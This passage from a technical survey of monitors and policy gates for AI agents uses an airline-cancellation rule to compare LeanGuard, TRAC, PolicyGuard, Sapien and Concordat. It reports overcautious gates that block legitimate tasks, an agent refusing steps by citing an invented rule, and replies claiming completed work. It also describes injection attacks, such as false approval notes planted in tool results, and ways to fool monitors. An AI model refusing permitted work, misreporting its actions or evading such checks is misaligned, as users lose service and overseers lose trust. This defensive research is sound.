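A better monitoring engine would not have helped. The main engine, MonPoly, flagged 347 STAC attacks. Its formally verified core, VeriMon, and an independently developed engine, DejaVu, flagged exactly the same ones.

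Labelling errors changed the results. The researchers' keyword list for approvals included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched tools with "Slack" in their names. After they fixed this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of benign sessions flagged fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

Some traces contain useful history, such as where the agent got a payee's name. Rules that use this history are better at separating attacks from ordinary sessions, but an attacker may be able to write into it. A single planted line defeated a simple check of where such values came from in 94% to 99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each value to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without reducing detection or flagging more benign sessions. A designer auditing a rule about payees should therefore require the trace to record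 which call returned the payee, because the name appearing in the text is weak evidence of where it came from.

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that formal monitoring adds value when the trace contains trustworthy history, and they propose a twelve-field trace format for recording it. They measured only whether rules fired on past sessions, and agents might act differently if a gate blocked their calls.

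### The limits of a proven evaluator

LeanGuard, by Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), *LEANGUARD*, shows how far a proof about the evaluator can go. Designers write its policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. The gate allows a call under this condition:

```
allow if and only if
    at least one applicable permit is true
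    and every applicable requirement is true
    and every applicable prohibition is false
    and the evaluation produced no errors
```

Sankar and colleagues prove that whenever the program allows a call, the condition holds under a separate mathematical definition of what the policy means. The proof covers every policy and every combination of call, facts and history. This rules out bugs such as handling "since the last confirmation" incorrectly.

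The facts come from an adapter, a piece of code that reads the company's systems and extracts what the policy needs. The theorem by Sankar and colleagues takes the adapter's output as given. It states that the agent cannot cause a forbidden change if the observations faithfully reflect the environment and every consequential call passes through the gate. Suppose the airline's adapter recorded a confirmation after the customer wrote "fine, whatever works". The theorem would still hold, and the gate would allow the cancellation even if she had meant only the gift card. The proof by Alamdari and colleagues has the same limit because it assumes a perfect labelling function.

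Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on *τ²-Bench* with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The agents made at least 33 state-changing calls that the Lean policy forbids when they ran without the gate, and none when they ran with it. The average success rate was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with a gate that explained its refusals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

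The Lean policies cover only the part of the written policy that a gate on tool calls can enforce, so an agent that makes no forbidden calls may still break the rest of the policy. An LLM judge checked sessions against the whole written policy and flagged 9.7% of those without the gate and 6.5% of those with the gate and its explanations. Some of these flags may be mistakes, because the judge was one of the tested models and also graded its own sessions.

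Of the 1,702 calls the gate blocked on *τ²-Bench*, 338, or about a fifth, would have changed a record without the customer's confirmation. These calls lacked the kind of fact Rule B needs, so the adapter's treatment of confirmations is especially important.

### Four ways a field can fail

A gate can still be unreliable when each marked value has a field, because the field can be empty, out of date, filled by the agent itself, or filled too late.

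An empty field can turn into permission by accident. Suppose a designer writes a rule against cancelling after the customer has changed her mind:

```python
def may_cancel(state):
    return not state["customer_withdrew"]
```

If nobody has recorded whether she withdrew, the value is `None`. Python evaluates `not None` as true, so the gate allows the cancellation. The function `rule_b` avoids this by requiring its fields to be exactly `True`. LeanGuard treats missing data as an error and blocks the call, so negating a missing fact cannot allow it.

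Refusing can also block legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with permission to read records but no approvals for changing them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks required no changes, the completion rate stayed the same. Whether a check should fail closed or fail open depends on the harm from each kind of error.

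A field can also be out of date. Suppose the customer clearly agrees to a refund of $412, but the airline recalculates it as $380 before the agent cancels. Her agreement no longer covers the action. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact proposal and to a revision of the relevant records, and accepts it only once. This would catch the new amount if the amount is part of the proposal or the records. It would not by itself catch a later message such as "actually, wait", because the message changes no record. Some program would have to interpret the message and revoke the confirmation.

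When the agent fills the field, the gate checks the agent's claim instead of the fact. `action_confirmed` has this weakness, as did the STAC monitor when it accepted `confirm_for_deletion` as an approval. An attacker can exploit it by hiding a false note of the customer's agreement in a tool result. If the model sets the field because of the note, the gate's check will pass.

LeanGuard does not let the model write approval records. In its main example, the customer confirms on a trusted screen, which supplies the evidence. An airline with its own app could similarly add a confirmation button, but an agent that serves customers only by text message would have to interpret their replies.

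Finally, a correct value that arrives after the tool has run cannot prevent the action. In Bhardwaj's live sessions, the judge evaluated responses that the agent had already produced. The software prompted the agent to rewrite a response that broke a soft rule, but only logged violations of hard rules, such as the ban on unauthorised trades. AgentAssert does not correct soft violations either unless the developer adds code to do so.

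The replay study shows that a check may have little time to act. In 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired only at that call. In the remaining 29.9%, no rule fired. A gate that holds each call until the verdict arrives could act in the first two groups, while a monitor that reports one call later would be too late for the 17.7%. The median early warning came one call before the harmful one, so a delay of two calls would also make at least half of the early warnings too late.

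The result of an action can also arrive too late for the next decision. If a cancellation request times out, the agent may try again without knowing whether the first attempt worked. LeanGuard records a reservation before it runs the tool, which blocks a second attempt at a single-use operation while the outcome is unknown. Similarly, a gate that uses a language model to interpret the customer's reply has to hold the tool call until the model responds.

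## Extracting facts from the conversation with a language model

Before a check on Rule B can run, something has to interpret the customer's words. A keyword search takes the least computation. Kang and colleagues describe an earlier system, PCAS, whose published airline policy tests the text of messages against hand-made keyword lists. A list with "yes" and "confirm" would miss "fine, whatever works" and accept "yes, but not today". A language model handles paraphrase better, and checking many rules requires one. Of the 43 requirements Kang and colleagues counted in the airline policy, 29 depend on the dialogue or on earlier tool results.

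A designer can use a model in three ways. A transcript judge reads the whole session and the rules, then reports which rules the agent broke. A turn-by-turn labeller decides only which propositions are true at each step, and ordinary code applies the rules to its labels. With a gate question, the model runs only when the agent proposes an action, to check whether the conditions for that action hold. Bhardwaj's judge for Agent Behavioral Contracts worked like a transcript judge, but on one response at a time.

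### Linear temporal logic and progression

Alamdari and colleagues use a labeller in TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a family of algorithms. At every step, the labeller receives the whole session so far, because a reply such as "fine, whatever works" means little without the question before it. The labeller can be a language model, a trained classifier or ordinary code.

TRAC's rules are formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". "Next p" means that p is true at the following step. "p until q" means that q becomes true at some point and p is true at every step before then. Other operators follow from these. "Eventually p" is the same as "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never happens. The core of Rule B is:

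```
(not cancel) until yes
```

LTL defines the truth of a formula over an infinite sequence of steps, but a monitor has only the steps so far. TRAC therefore reports a rule as violated if no continuation of the session could satisfy it, satisfied if every continuation would, and undecided otherwise. The invoice rule, like some others, stays undecided forever because the company can always pay late or receive another invoice. Adding a deadline solves this, as in a rule from the TRAC experiments that allows an agent to take a knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. The monitor can report a violation at the fourth step if the agent has cut nothing by then.

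To reach a verdict, TRAC uses progression, which rewrites the formula after each step so that it describes only what the rest of the session must satisfy. A proposition becomes True or False according to the labels. An "until" formula follows this rule:

```
progress(p until q) = progress(q) or (progress(p) and (p until q))
```

If q is true now, the rule is satisfied. If only p is true now, the same formula carries over to the next step. If neither is true, the rule is violated.

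The table applies this to the airline session. The four steps are the customer's three messages and the tool call, and F stands for `(not cancel) until yes`. The last two columns differ only in how the labeller classifies the third message.

| Step | Event | If the labeller reads step 3 as a yes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She asks to cancel K7QX2M | False or (True and F) = F, undecided | False or (True and F) = F, undecided |
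| 2 | She gives her reason and asks about a gift card | False or (True and F) = F, undecided | False or (True and F) = F, undecided |
| 3 | "fine, whatever works" | True or (True and F) = True, satisfied | False or (True and F) = F, undecided |
| 4 | The agent calls `cancel_reservation` | True stays True, so the call passes | False or (False and F) = False, violated |

The logic is correct in both columns. Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are right, but their proof assumes a perfect labeller, so the airline can't use it to determine which column describes what the customer meant. Progression can also leave a rule undecided after its outcome is settled, but this rarely happens with practical rules.

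TRAC records a witness for each verdict, which lists the steps where the formula changed, with their text and labels. If the labeller marked step 3 as a yes, the witness would contain only that step. A reviewer checking why the cancellation passed would then see the text of that step, "fine, whatever works".

### The effect of one false "yes"

Once a formula has become True, progression never changes it, so a single false yes disables the rule for the rest of the session. For example, a labeller might mistake the customer's first message for a yes because she asks for a cancellation in it. The rule would then be satisfied before the agent had described the refund, and the agent could cancel K7QX2M and any other reservation she holds without violating the rule. A genuine yes also permits every later cancellation, so this formula is too weak even with perfect labels.

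TRAC has a variant that resets a rule after each verdict so that it can detect repeated violations, but resetting doesn't help here. Suppose the customer clearly agrees at step 3 and the labeller marks "yes" as true only at that step. The monitor reports that the rule is satisfied and starts again with F. At step 4 it finds a cancellation with no new "yes", so it reports a violation even though the customer agreed.

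A better repair is to tie each yes to one proposal, as LeanGuard does. When the agent describes a change, the surrounding program gives that proposal an identifier, p, which stands for the exact reservation, refund amount and payment method. It then adds a rule for that proposal alone:

```
(not cancel(p)) until yes(p)
```

The program also refuses any cancellation that matches no open proposal, and closes a proposal once its cancellation has run. The customer's first message can no longer count as consent, because no proposal existed when she wrote it. If she has a second reservation, it keeps its own rule, and her yes to cancelling K7QX2M makes only the rule for K7QX2M True. Progression suits this design because the program can add a formula during the session without rebuilding an automaton.

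If the labeller mistakes a reply for a yes to cancelling K7QX2M, that cancellation still goes through. The repair confines the error to one proposal but does not make it less likely. It may make the labeller's job harder, because the labeller must work out which proposal a reply refers to when several are open.

### TRAC on task logs

Alamdari and colleagues compared labellers with transcript judges on logs from three simulated environments. In IPC Trucks, a logistics problem from a planning competition, the agent delivers 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 3 before package 2. In TextWorld, the agent prepares a meal in a text-based kitchen under four rules. In ScienceWorld, the agent measures a substance's temperature under five rules. The logs came from several models, which sometimes broke rules in their instructions.

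The judges read a whole log with the rules in plain language and reported the violations for each action. Some judges also received examples of compliance and violation, and others received those examples plus a correct list of the propositions true at each step. In the TRAC condition, the same models only labelled the steps. The researchers scored each method by F1, which falls when a method misses violations or reports false ones, and averaged the scores over 40 runs.

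TRAC with a model as labeller scored highest in all three environments. Small labellers did better than the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving a judge perfect labels did not reliably improve its score, which suggests that the judges' main difficulty was tracking the order of events rather than recognising them.

The labellers' own accuracy varied more between environments than between models:

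| Labeller | IPC Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

All six models score within two points of each other on IPC Trucks, although they differ greatly in size. Their errors are more likely to come from propositions that the prompt defines unclearly, or that depend on earlier steps, such as whether a storage area is free, than from weakness in the models, which would probably have produced a wider spread. In that case, defining the propositions better might help, though using a larger model as the labeller would not.

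The comparison somewhat favours TRAC. The correct answers came from TRAC itself, running on exact labels, so TRAC with a model labeller could go wrong only through its labels. A judge could also be marked wrong for reading a rule differently. The prompt also asked the judge for a verdict on every action in a single answer, while the labeller got smaller questions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may do better.

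A second set of experiments isolated reasoning about time. The researchers generated lists of random events, such as a red oval next to a deer, and asked models whether event A occurred and event B followed at some later step. Half of the lists satisfied this rule, so guessing would score 50%. Smaller models began to fail when A and B were about 10 steps apart and fell almost to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. Frontier models stayed accurate on this simple rule, but their accuracy also fell with distance on a complex rule that permitted 16 sequences of events.

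Accuracy also fell as the number of rules in one prompt rose from 1 to 20. Again, the drop occurred mainly in smaller models for the simple rule, but also in frontier models for the complex one. Rewriting the rules more precisely or adding the LTL formula did not reliably help.

These results support using code to track many rules over long logs, but they matter less for Rule B. The rule is simple, and the customer's yes usually comes just before the cancellation, so a frontier model could probably check their order without code. Deciding whether the customer agreed is harder, and the experiments hardly test that. Their logs consist of actions such as "LOAD package1 into area a1", with no customer dialogue, so 98% accuracy on them is little evidence of accuracy on replies like "fine, whatever works".

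Alamdari and colleagues also used TRAC to prevent violations. Their software sampled possible continuations up to three steps ahead and intervened if a violation looked too likely. It either chose the best of five alternative outputs, added a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or took the action from a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. However, the sampling assumes that no new input arrives during those steps. That assumption fits a delivery plan better than a conversation, where the next event is often the customer's reply.

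### Monitors for conversations

Other systems apply the same division of labour to dialogue. *SpecGuard* (2026) targets jailbreaks in which a user gradually leads a model towards a forbidden answer over several messages. Its propositions describe the user's current message, the model's current reply and the history, such as whether an aim from an earlier message is still active. SpecGuard compiles each rule into a finite-state monitor. When a rule matches, the monitor lists the turns and propositions responsible, much like TRAC's witness.

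TemporalGuard uses past-time temporal logic, which, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, enforces constraints on a conversation up to the moment of the check. A past-time version of Rule B would be:

```
whenever the agent cancels:
    the customer has said yes, and since then
    the agent has made no new proposal and no other cancellation
```

A gate can evaluate this rule as soon as the agent proposes a call, because the rule refers only to earlier events. The rule applies separately to each cancellation, so one yes can't switch it off permanently. A labeller is still needed to find the yes.

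*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracks which statements in a conversation depend on others. For each message, a language model called the Interpreter picks one or more of eight operations, such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. Ordinary code then updates a map of what each claim depends on and whether it still stands. A new statement counts as grounded if it and every claim it depends on, directly or indirectly, still stand.

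The code can also search the map in reverse, from a withdrawn claim to everything that depended on it. If the map links the airline customer's agreement to a refund of $412, the code can flag the agreement as unsupported once that amount changes. He and colleagues prove that this search finds exactly the claims with a recorded path to the withdrawn one. The search therefore misses the agreement if the Interpreter never recorded its link to the refund amount.

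He and colleagues tested how well models using the system answered questions after facts had changed. In one benchmark, models read a stream of facts, 35% to 40% of which are later replaced, and must then give the current values. With the system, accuracy on questions that require a single fact rose from a range of 0.46 to 0.95 across models to a range of 0.94 to 0.98. On a separate test of revised beliefs, a 7-billion-parameter model with the verifier did better than GPT-4o without it.

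These accuracy figures come from runs that skipped the step that is hardest for Rule B, because the benchmark supplied the updates in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted every update from raw text, the system still beat a baseline that retrieves relevant passages. The tests measure answers to questions and don't show whether the system would stop an improper action. He and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot alter the conversation record that the Interpreter reads, but in customer service the customer writes part of that record.

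### Reading the whole dialogue before each change

Kang and colleagues' verifier, PolicyGuard, makes one model call whenever the agent proposes to change a record. The model receives the proposed tool call, the written policy, the conversation, earlier tool results and a checklist for that tool, which another model generates from the policy in advance. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the tool call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent one to three sentences describing what is missing. For K7QX2M, the message might be to ask the customer to confirm the cancellation and the refund to her credit card.

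The table shows the share of the 50 airline tasks in *τ²-Bench* that each agent solved in all four attempts. The same model served as both agent and verifier. ToolGuard, the comparison system, uses Python checks that can't read the dialogue.

| Model | No verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

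Statistical tests that pool the three models support an overall gain, although some results for individual models could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled all 24 correctly in every attempt, compared with 18, 23 and 18 without it. On the 26 tasks that require a change, the number solved in all four attempts stayed at 5 for the first agent, rose from 13 to 15 for the second and stayed at 6 for the third. Gains elsewhere were tiny. With PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4 solved one more task out of 114 in retail and one more in telecom.

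Kang and colleagues then removed the conversation from the verifier's input, using GPT 5.4 and a version without the checklist. The verifier could no longer see whether the customer had agreed to a change, so it could satisfy Rule B only by refusing every change. It did so, and the agent's success rate on tasks that require a change fell from 26% of attempts to zero. Correct refusals rose from 95.8% to 99.0%.

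The form of the question may also matter. GPT 5.4 solved 5 of the 26 change tasks in all four attempts when it had no verifier, 2 when it had a verifier without the checklist, and 5 when the verifier had the checklist. The difference between the two verifiers is not statistically established, but it suggests that a general question about compliance can make a model too cautious. In the SOPBench experiment by Xiao and colleagues, a second model judged every call and was also too cautious.

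A separate verifier also did better than self-review. When GPT 5.4 had to review its own proposed changes using the same policy and checklist, it solved 50% of tasks in all four attempts, versus 58% with PolicyGuard.

Since the verifier reads the same text as the agent, an attacker may be able to mislead both. Kang and colleagues tried three simple attacks on the 24 refusal tasks: a false claim that a supervisor had approved the change, a false claim that the customer's identity had been verified, and a false note of pre-approval planted in tool results. With PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4 handled 21, 23 and 22 of the tasks correctly in all four attempts under the three attacks respectively, compared with 18, 17 and 16 without it. The attacks used fixed text, so an attacker who adapts to the verifier's replies might succeed more often.

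The verifier can also fail to give a usable answer. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of adaptive conversational attacks, includes a version of PolicyGuard that fails open, so a malformed answer or an outage at the model's provider lets the call through. An attacker who could make the verifier produce malformed output could get a call through without persuading it. Kang and colleagues note that a company can make the verifier fail closed instead. PolicyGuard also doesn't check promises. If the agent promises a customer a refund but never calls the refund tool, the verifier doesn't run.

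### Narrow questions and injected text

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, ask the model much less. Sapien is a policy engine for general-purpose agents. Before the agent starts work, a model writes a policy for the task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy lists the permitted sequences of tool calls and the conditions on their arguments. Code checks most of these conditions, but some need a model to interpret text. For the request "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", a simplified policy might be:

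```python
read_file(path="notes.md")@notes .
send_email(to="alice@corp.com", body=PREDICATE(is_summary))

def is_summary(body):
    return verify_with_ai(
        "Does the email faithfully summarise the document?",
        notes.result, body)
```

The dot means "then", and `@notes` saves the result of the first call. The judge receives only the document and the proposed email, and returns yes or no. Text planted elsewhere in the session therefore cannot reach it directly.

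The document may still contain an attack. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the damage is limited because the judge's answer can only narrow what the rest of the policy permits. Suppose a hidden line in notes.md takes over the agent and causes the judge to answer yes. The attacker could then make the agent send Alice a false summary. The agent still couldn't email anyone else or send a second message, because code enforces those limits.

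Sapien's security analysis assumes the worst case, in which the attacker controls the agent completely and every AI check returns yes. Sapien's policies still ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, compared with 32% for a simple list of permitted tools. The analysis does not measure how often an attacker could fool the AI judge.

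In more than 80% of the remaining attacks on each benchmark, telling harmful from harmless behaviour depended on what some text meant. In most of these, the harmful part was text the agent wrote, such as a false file or message. Sapien either left that text unrestricted or relied on an AI to check it. The narrowing argument is therefore weakest for rules that rely heavily on the model's judgement.

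Rule B is such a rule. Code can verify that K7QX2M belongs to the customer and that the booking is less than 24 hours old. If injected text makes the judge wrongly conclude that she consented, both limits still hold, but the agent cancels a booking she may have wanted to keep, which is the harm the rule should prevent.

The protection also depends on how a designer combines the conditions. With the insurance exception, the airline's rule on late cancellations becomes:

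```python
within_24_hours or (insured and ai_reason_is_covered)
```

An insured customer whose booking is two days old can cancel only if the model returns True. To find the worst case, a designer can replace each model output with whichever value permits more. Here that value is True, which reduces the policy to `within_24_hours or insured`. An attacker who fools the model can therefore get a late cancellation for any insured customer, but not for anyone else. For a condition such as `not ai_customer_withdrew`, the permissive value is False. If the remaining policy would allow unacceptable harm, the designer needs a more reliable source for that fact than a model's reading of text.

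Narrow checks can also block legitimate work. In one AgentDojo task, a judge rejected an update to a rent "standing order" because the environment stored it as a one-time payment. An attacker could cause similar refusals by planting text that makes the judge answer no, but this would block an action rather than cause a harmful one.

### Cost, delay and exposure to untrusted text

The table compares the procedures, with separate rows for PolicyGuard's broad question at the gate and Sapien's narrow one.

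| Procedure | When the model runs | What it reads | Effect of one wrong "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge | Once per session, or again after each turn | The whole session and all the rules | A violation goes unreported |
| Turn-by-turn labeller (TRAC) | At every step | The latest step and as much history as it needs | The rule may stay satisfied for the rest of the session |
| Broad gate question (PolicyGuard) | Before each change to a record | The dialogue, tool results, policy and checklist | One improper change goes through |
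| Narrow gate question (Sapien) | Before calls with a condition that code can't check | Only the texts to compare | One condition fails to restrict the call |

A transcript judge that runs once is the cheapest to add, but its verdict comes too late to stop anything. Running it after every turn means paying to process the whole conversation each time. A labeller makes more calls than a judge that runs once, but each question is small, and TRAC's results suggest that a cheap model may be good enough for simple events. The labeller can also label the customer's message while the agent is writing its answer, so the gate may not have to wait. However, it runs even in sessions where the agent never tries to change anything.

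Gate questions avoid that drawback but delay the action. In Sapien, code checks take less than a millisecond per step, while AI checks add 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task. Sapien also writes a new policy for every request, which takes 43 to 100 seconds per task. An airline with fixed rules could write its policy once.

PolicyGuard's refusals also lengthen conversations. On tasks that require a change, PolicyGuard added an average of 1.7 to 3.8 turns to sessions of about 18 to 23 turns. ToolGuard added 3.9 to 5.8, probably because its fixed error messages don't include instructions for correcting the problem. Replacing GPT 5.4 with the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the verifier cut the cost per attempt by about 13% but lowered the share of tasks solved in all four attempts from 58% to 52%.

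Reading less text reduces both cost and exposure to attack, but it can remove context that the model needs. For K7QX2M, the narrowest question would include only the agent's proposal and the reply "fine, whatever works". Those two messages alone look like consent, but the customer's earlier message about a gift card puts that in doubt. PolicyGuard's input would include that message, along with every tool result in which an attacker could have planted text. The airline could instead give the model the proposal and everything the customer has written since she asked to cancel. The program that runs the loop records who wrote each message, so it can leave the tool results out.

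## Keeping a typed record outside the conversation

A labeller or judge interprets the conversation after the customer has written it. A designer can instead build the agent so that each important fact goes into a named field when it arises, and the checks read that field. This typed record is structured state that software maintains outside the conversation.

The idea is older than agents built on language models. In dialogue state tracking, a program keeps a list of slots for a task, such as the destination and date of a flight, and updates their values after every turn. Researchers held a public challenge on it in 2013. After the fourth message of the airline session, the slots might be:

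```python
slots = {
    "request":       "cancel",
    "reservation":   "K7QX2M",
    "reason":        "change of plans",
    "refund_method": "gift card",
}
```

Slots make some conflicts easy to detect. In the fifth message the agent offers a refund to the customer's credit card, and code can compare that offer with the gift card in `refund_method`. The comparison doesn't show what she meant by "fine, whatever works", but when the two differ, the program can have the agent ask her again.

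A tracker still has to fill the slots from text, so it can make the same mistakes as a turn-by-turn labeller. *SKILL.state* (Badhe, Tiwari and Chung, 2026) points out that these systems also keep the full transcript alongside the slots. Newer designs differ mainly in who writes the fields and how strongly the fields control what the agent does.

### A record that advances on receipts

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured the effect of that control. Its agent carries out a procurement project. The user supplies a plan of 5 to 18 steps, such as selecting a vendor and placing the order, and then asks for the steps out of sequence over 44 turns. Midway, the user cancels one step and changes the prerequisites of others.

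The record is a task-state machine, a graph of the steps and their prerequisites. Software works out the status of each step from top to bottom:

```
status(step) =
    CANCELLED  if the user has cancelled the step
    DONE       if the software has a receipt for it
    BLOCKED    if any prerequisite is not yet DONE
    TODO       otherwise
```

The agent's own model compiles the graph from the user's plan and later updates it from the message that changes the plan. Only a receipt can mark a step as done. In the main tests, a receipt is a line in the agent's reply combining the step's code with a work-order number, which is new for each request. In a version with real tools, the tool writes the number into a file. If the agent merely writes that it has placed the order, the record doesn't change.

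For each request, an additional model call, the matcher, identifies which step the user means and checks whether the user has explicitly told the agent to repeat a finished step.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the agent this state at four levels of strength:

- **Raw transcript:** the agent has only the plan and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** software adds the correct status of every step to each user message.
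- **Directive:** software adds one instruction about the requested step, for example that it is already done and the agent should not redo it.
- **Enforcement:** the agent gets the same instruction, and a gate also rejects any step that is cancelled, blocked, or done without an order to repeat it.

Every project contained traps, including two new requests for steps that were already finished. A project counted as a success only if the agent handled every request correctly. The table gives the success rates on 15-step projects. In the table, "reasoning" means the model wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

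| Level | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 32% | 50% | 63% | 69% | 38% |
| Checklist | 36% | 59% | 88% | 84% | 94% |
| Directive | 75% | 87% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| Enforcement | 97% | 98% | 93% | 97% | 97% |

Each Qwen figure comes from 128 projects and each DeepSeek figure from 32. DeepSeek's instructions also lacked a sentence saying that each step is performed only once. On a revised schedule of requests, adding that sentence raised DeepSeek's success with reasoning and the raw transcript from 16 projects to all 32. A strong model with clear instructions may therefore not need a record for a task like this, although 32 projects is a small sample.

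An accurate checklist helped the weaker models surprisingly little. To find out why, the researchers replayed the turns in which the user asked again for a finished step. Qwen3-235B repeated the step in 52 of 248 cases, and in 42 of those its reply never mentioned that the step was done. It checked the prerequisites, found them complete and went ahead. When the researchers erased its earlier reply containing the receipt, the repeat rate rose from 21% to 79%, and adding the checklist only halved that rate. The model seems to have relied on its own past output to determine which steps were finished.

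Qwen3-235B succeeded 79% of the time when it kept its own list of finished steps, against 59% when it received the checklist. But in all 20 cases where it kept its own list and repeated a step immediately on request, the list had marked that step as done. Moving the directive from the user's message to the system message, which holds the agent's standing instructions, cut success at the directive level from 87% to 48%. A designer who only displays the record to the model should test that the model acts on it.

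### Errors in the compiled state and the matcher

The enforcement gate works even when the model ignores instructions, but it depends on an accurate record. Zhang and colleagues traced 68 cases in which Qwen3-235B failed to carry out a step it should have. In 35 of them, the compiled graph wrongly marked the step as blocked. In 17, the agent declined to perform a step despite the software's instruction, sometimes citing an invented rule that the project had been terminated. The other 16 had a wrong code or work-order number.

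The models copied at least 99.5% of the original plan's prerequisites and codes correctly. They were less reliable on the message that changed the plan. Qwen3.6-35B correctly extracted a dropped prerequisite only 68% of the time. Many of these mistakes never affected a later request, and replacing the compiled graph with a perfect one saved Qwen3-235B at most two projects in 128.

Deliberate damage to the record did more harm. Success at the enforcement level fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 random errors per project, and to 41% with about two. The worst error was a step falsely marked as done. All 12 projects with only this error failed, mostly because the agent followed the record and skipped the step. Rebuilding the list of finished steps from the log of receipts would have corrected nearly all of the affected decisions, so a designer should keep that log separate from the current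 state.

The matcher was a weaker part of the system. In the main tests, the requests followed fixed templates, and the matcher identified the right step almost every time. When another model reworded the requests, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 98%. Success dropped from 100% to 78% at the enforcement level and from 92% to 58% at the directive level, while the two levels without a matcher didn't get worse. Each project had 19 requests of this kind, and one wrong match was enough to make the project fail. In a typical failure, the user asked for "the major equipment acquisition", the matcher chose a different equipment step that was already finished, and the software instructed the agent not to redo it.

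A gate on task state also doesn't check whether the user wanted a permitted step. When requests could refer to either of two eligible steps, the agent should have asked which one the user meant, but with the gate in place it carried out a step without asking in 32 of 111 cases. In the tests with real tools, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes responded to a request for a blocked step by performing all the prerequisites first, which the gate allowed. A stricter gate that accepted only the requested step eliminated this behavior.

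Rejections can also mislead the user. With Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 replies containing a rejected action read as if the work had been completed, because the rejection reached the agent only on the next turn. Returning the rejection within the same turn, before the agent wrote its final reply, removed all such cases. Without this change, the airline's customer might believe that her flight was cancelled when the gate had blocked the call.

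Two outside benchmarks show when enforcement helps. On the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, a gate over database state raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39% to 54%, but made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted the forbidden changes. PM-Bench tests whether an agent recognises from free text that a planned action is due. The smaller model scored 0.63 with the raw transcript, 0.72 with a checklist and 0.55 with a gate that enforced the matcher's judgement. That gate refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct.

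Rule B is more like PM-Bench than the procurement projects. A successful `cancel_reservation` call produces a receipt, so code can record that K7QX2M is cancelled, but the customer's consent produces no receipt unless the designer creates a way for her to give one.

### Giving the decision to a person

In Concordat, a library by Sikaroudi, a developer writes the agent as a Python class and labels each method with the state in which it is legal and the state that follows. At every turn, Concordat offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. If the model calls any other tool, Concordat returns an error and doesn't run it.

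A method marked `@human` is a decision that the model can request but can't make. The software passes the question to an approver, a function that the application supplies and that returns "approve" or "reject". In simplified form, Rule B becomes:

```python
class CancellationAgent(Agent):
    final = {"cancelled", "kept"}

    @tool(when="start", then="described")
    def describe_cancellation(self, reservation_id: str) -> str:
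        self.proposal = load_proposal(reservation_id)
        return self.proposal.text

    @human(when="described", approve="agreed", reject="kept")
    def ask_customer(self) -> str:
        return self.proposal.text    # shown above Yes and No buttons

    @tool(when="agreed", then="cancelled")
    def cancel_reservation(self) -> str:
        return airline.cancel(self.proposal)
```

If the customer types "fine, whatever works", the state stays at "described" and the model has no cancellation tool. It can only have the software show her the buttons. Once she presses Yes, the state becomes "agreed" and the model gets the `cancel_reservation` tool. The tool takes no arguments because the protocol tracks only the order of steps. If the model could supply a reservation number when calling it, it could get approval for one booking and cancel another.

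Concordat checks the protocol when the developer defines the class. It rejects a protocol that contains a state the agent can never reach or can never finish from. It also rejects a modified version of an agent that bypasses the original's steps. For example, a developer who extends a refund agent can't add an `instant_refund` tool that skips human approval.

Sikaroudi tested a simpler protocol on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. It has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed", and the agent can change the database only in "confirmed". The study used the simulated customer's messages instead of a confirmation button. A message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the session to "confirmed", and any other message from the customer moved it back to "chatting". To stress-test the rule, Sikaroudi told the customers to object to the agent's first request for confirmation, with a reply such as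 "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

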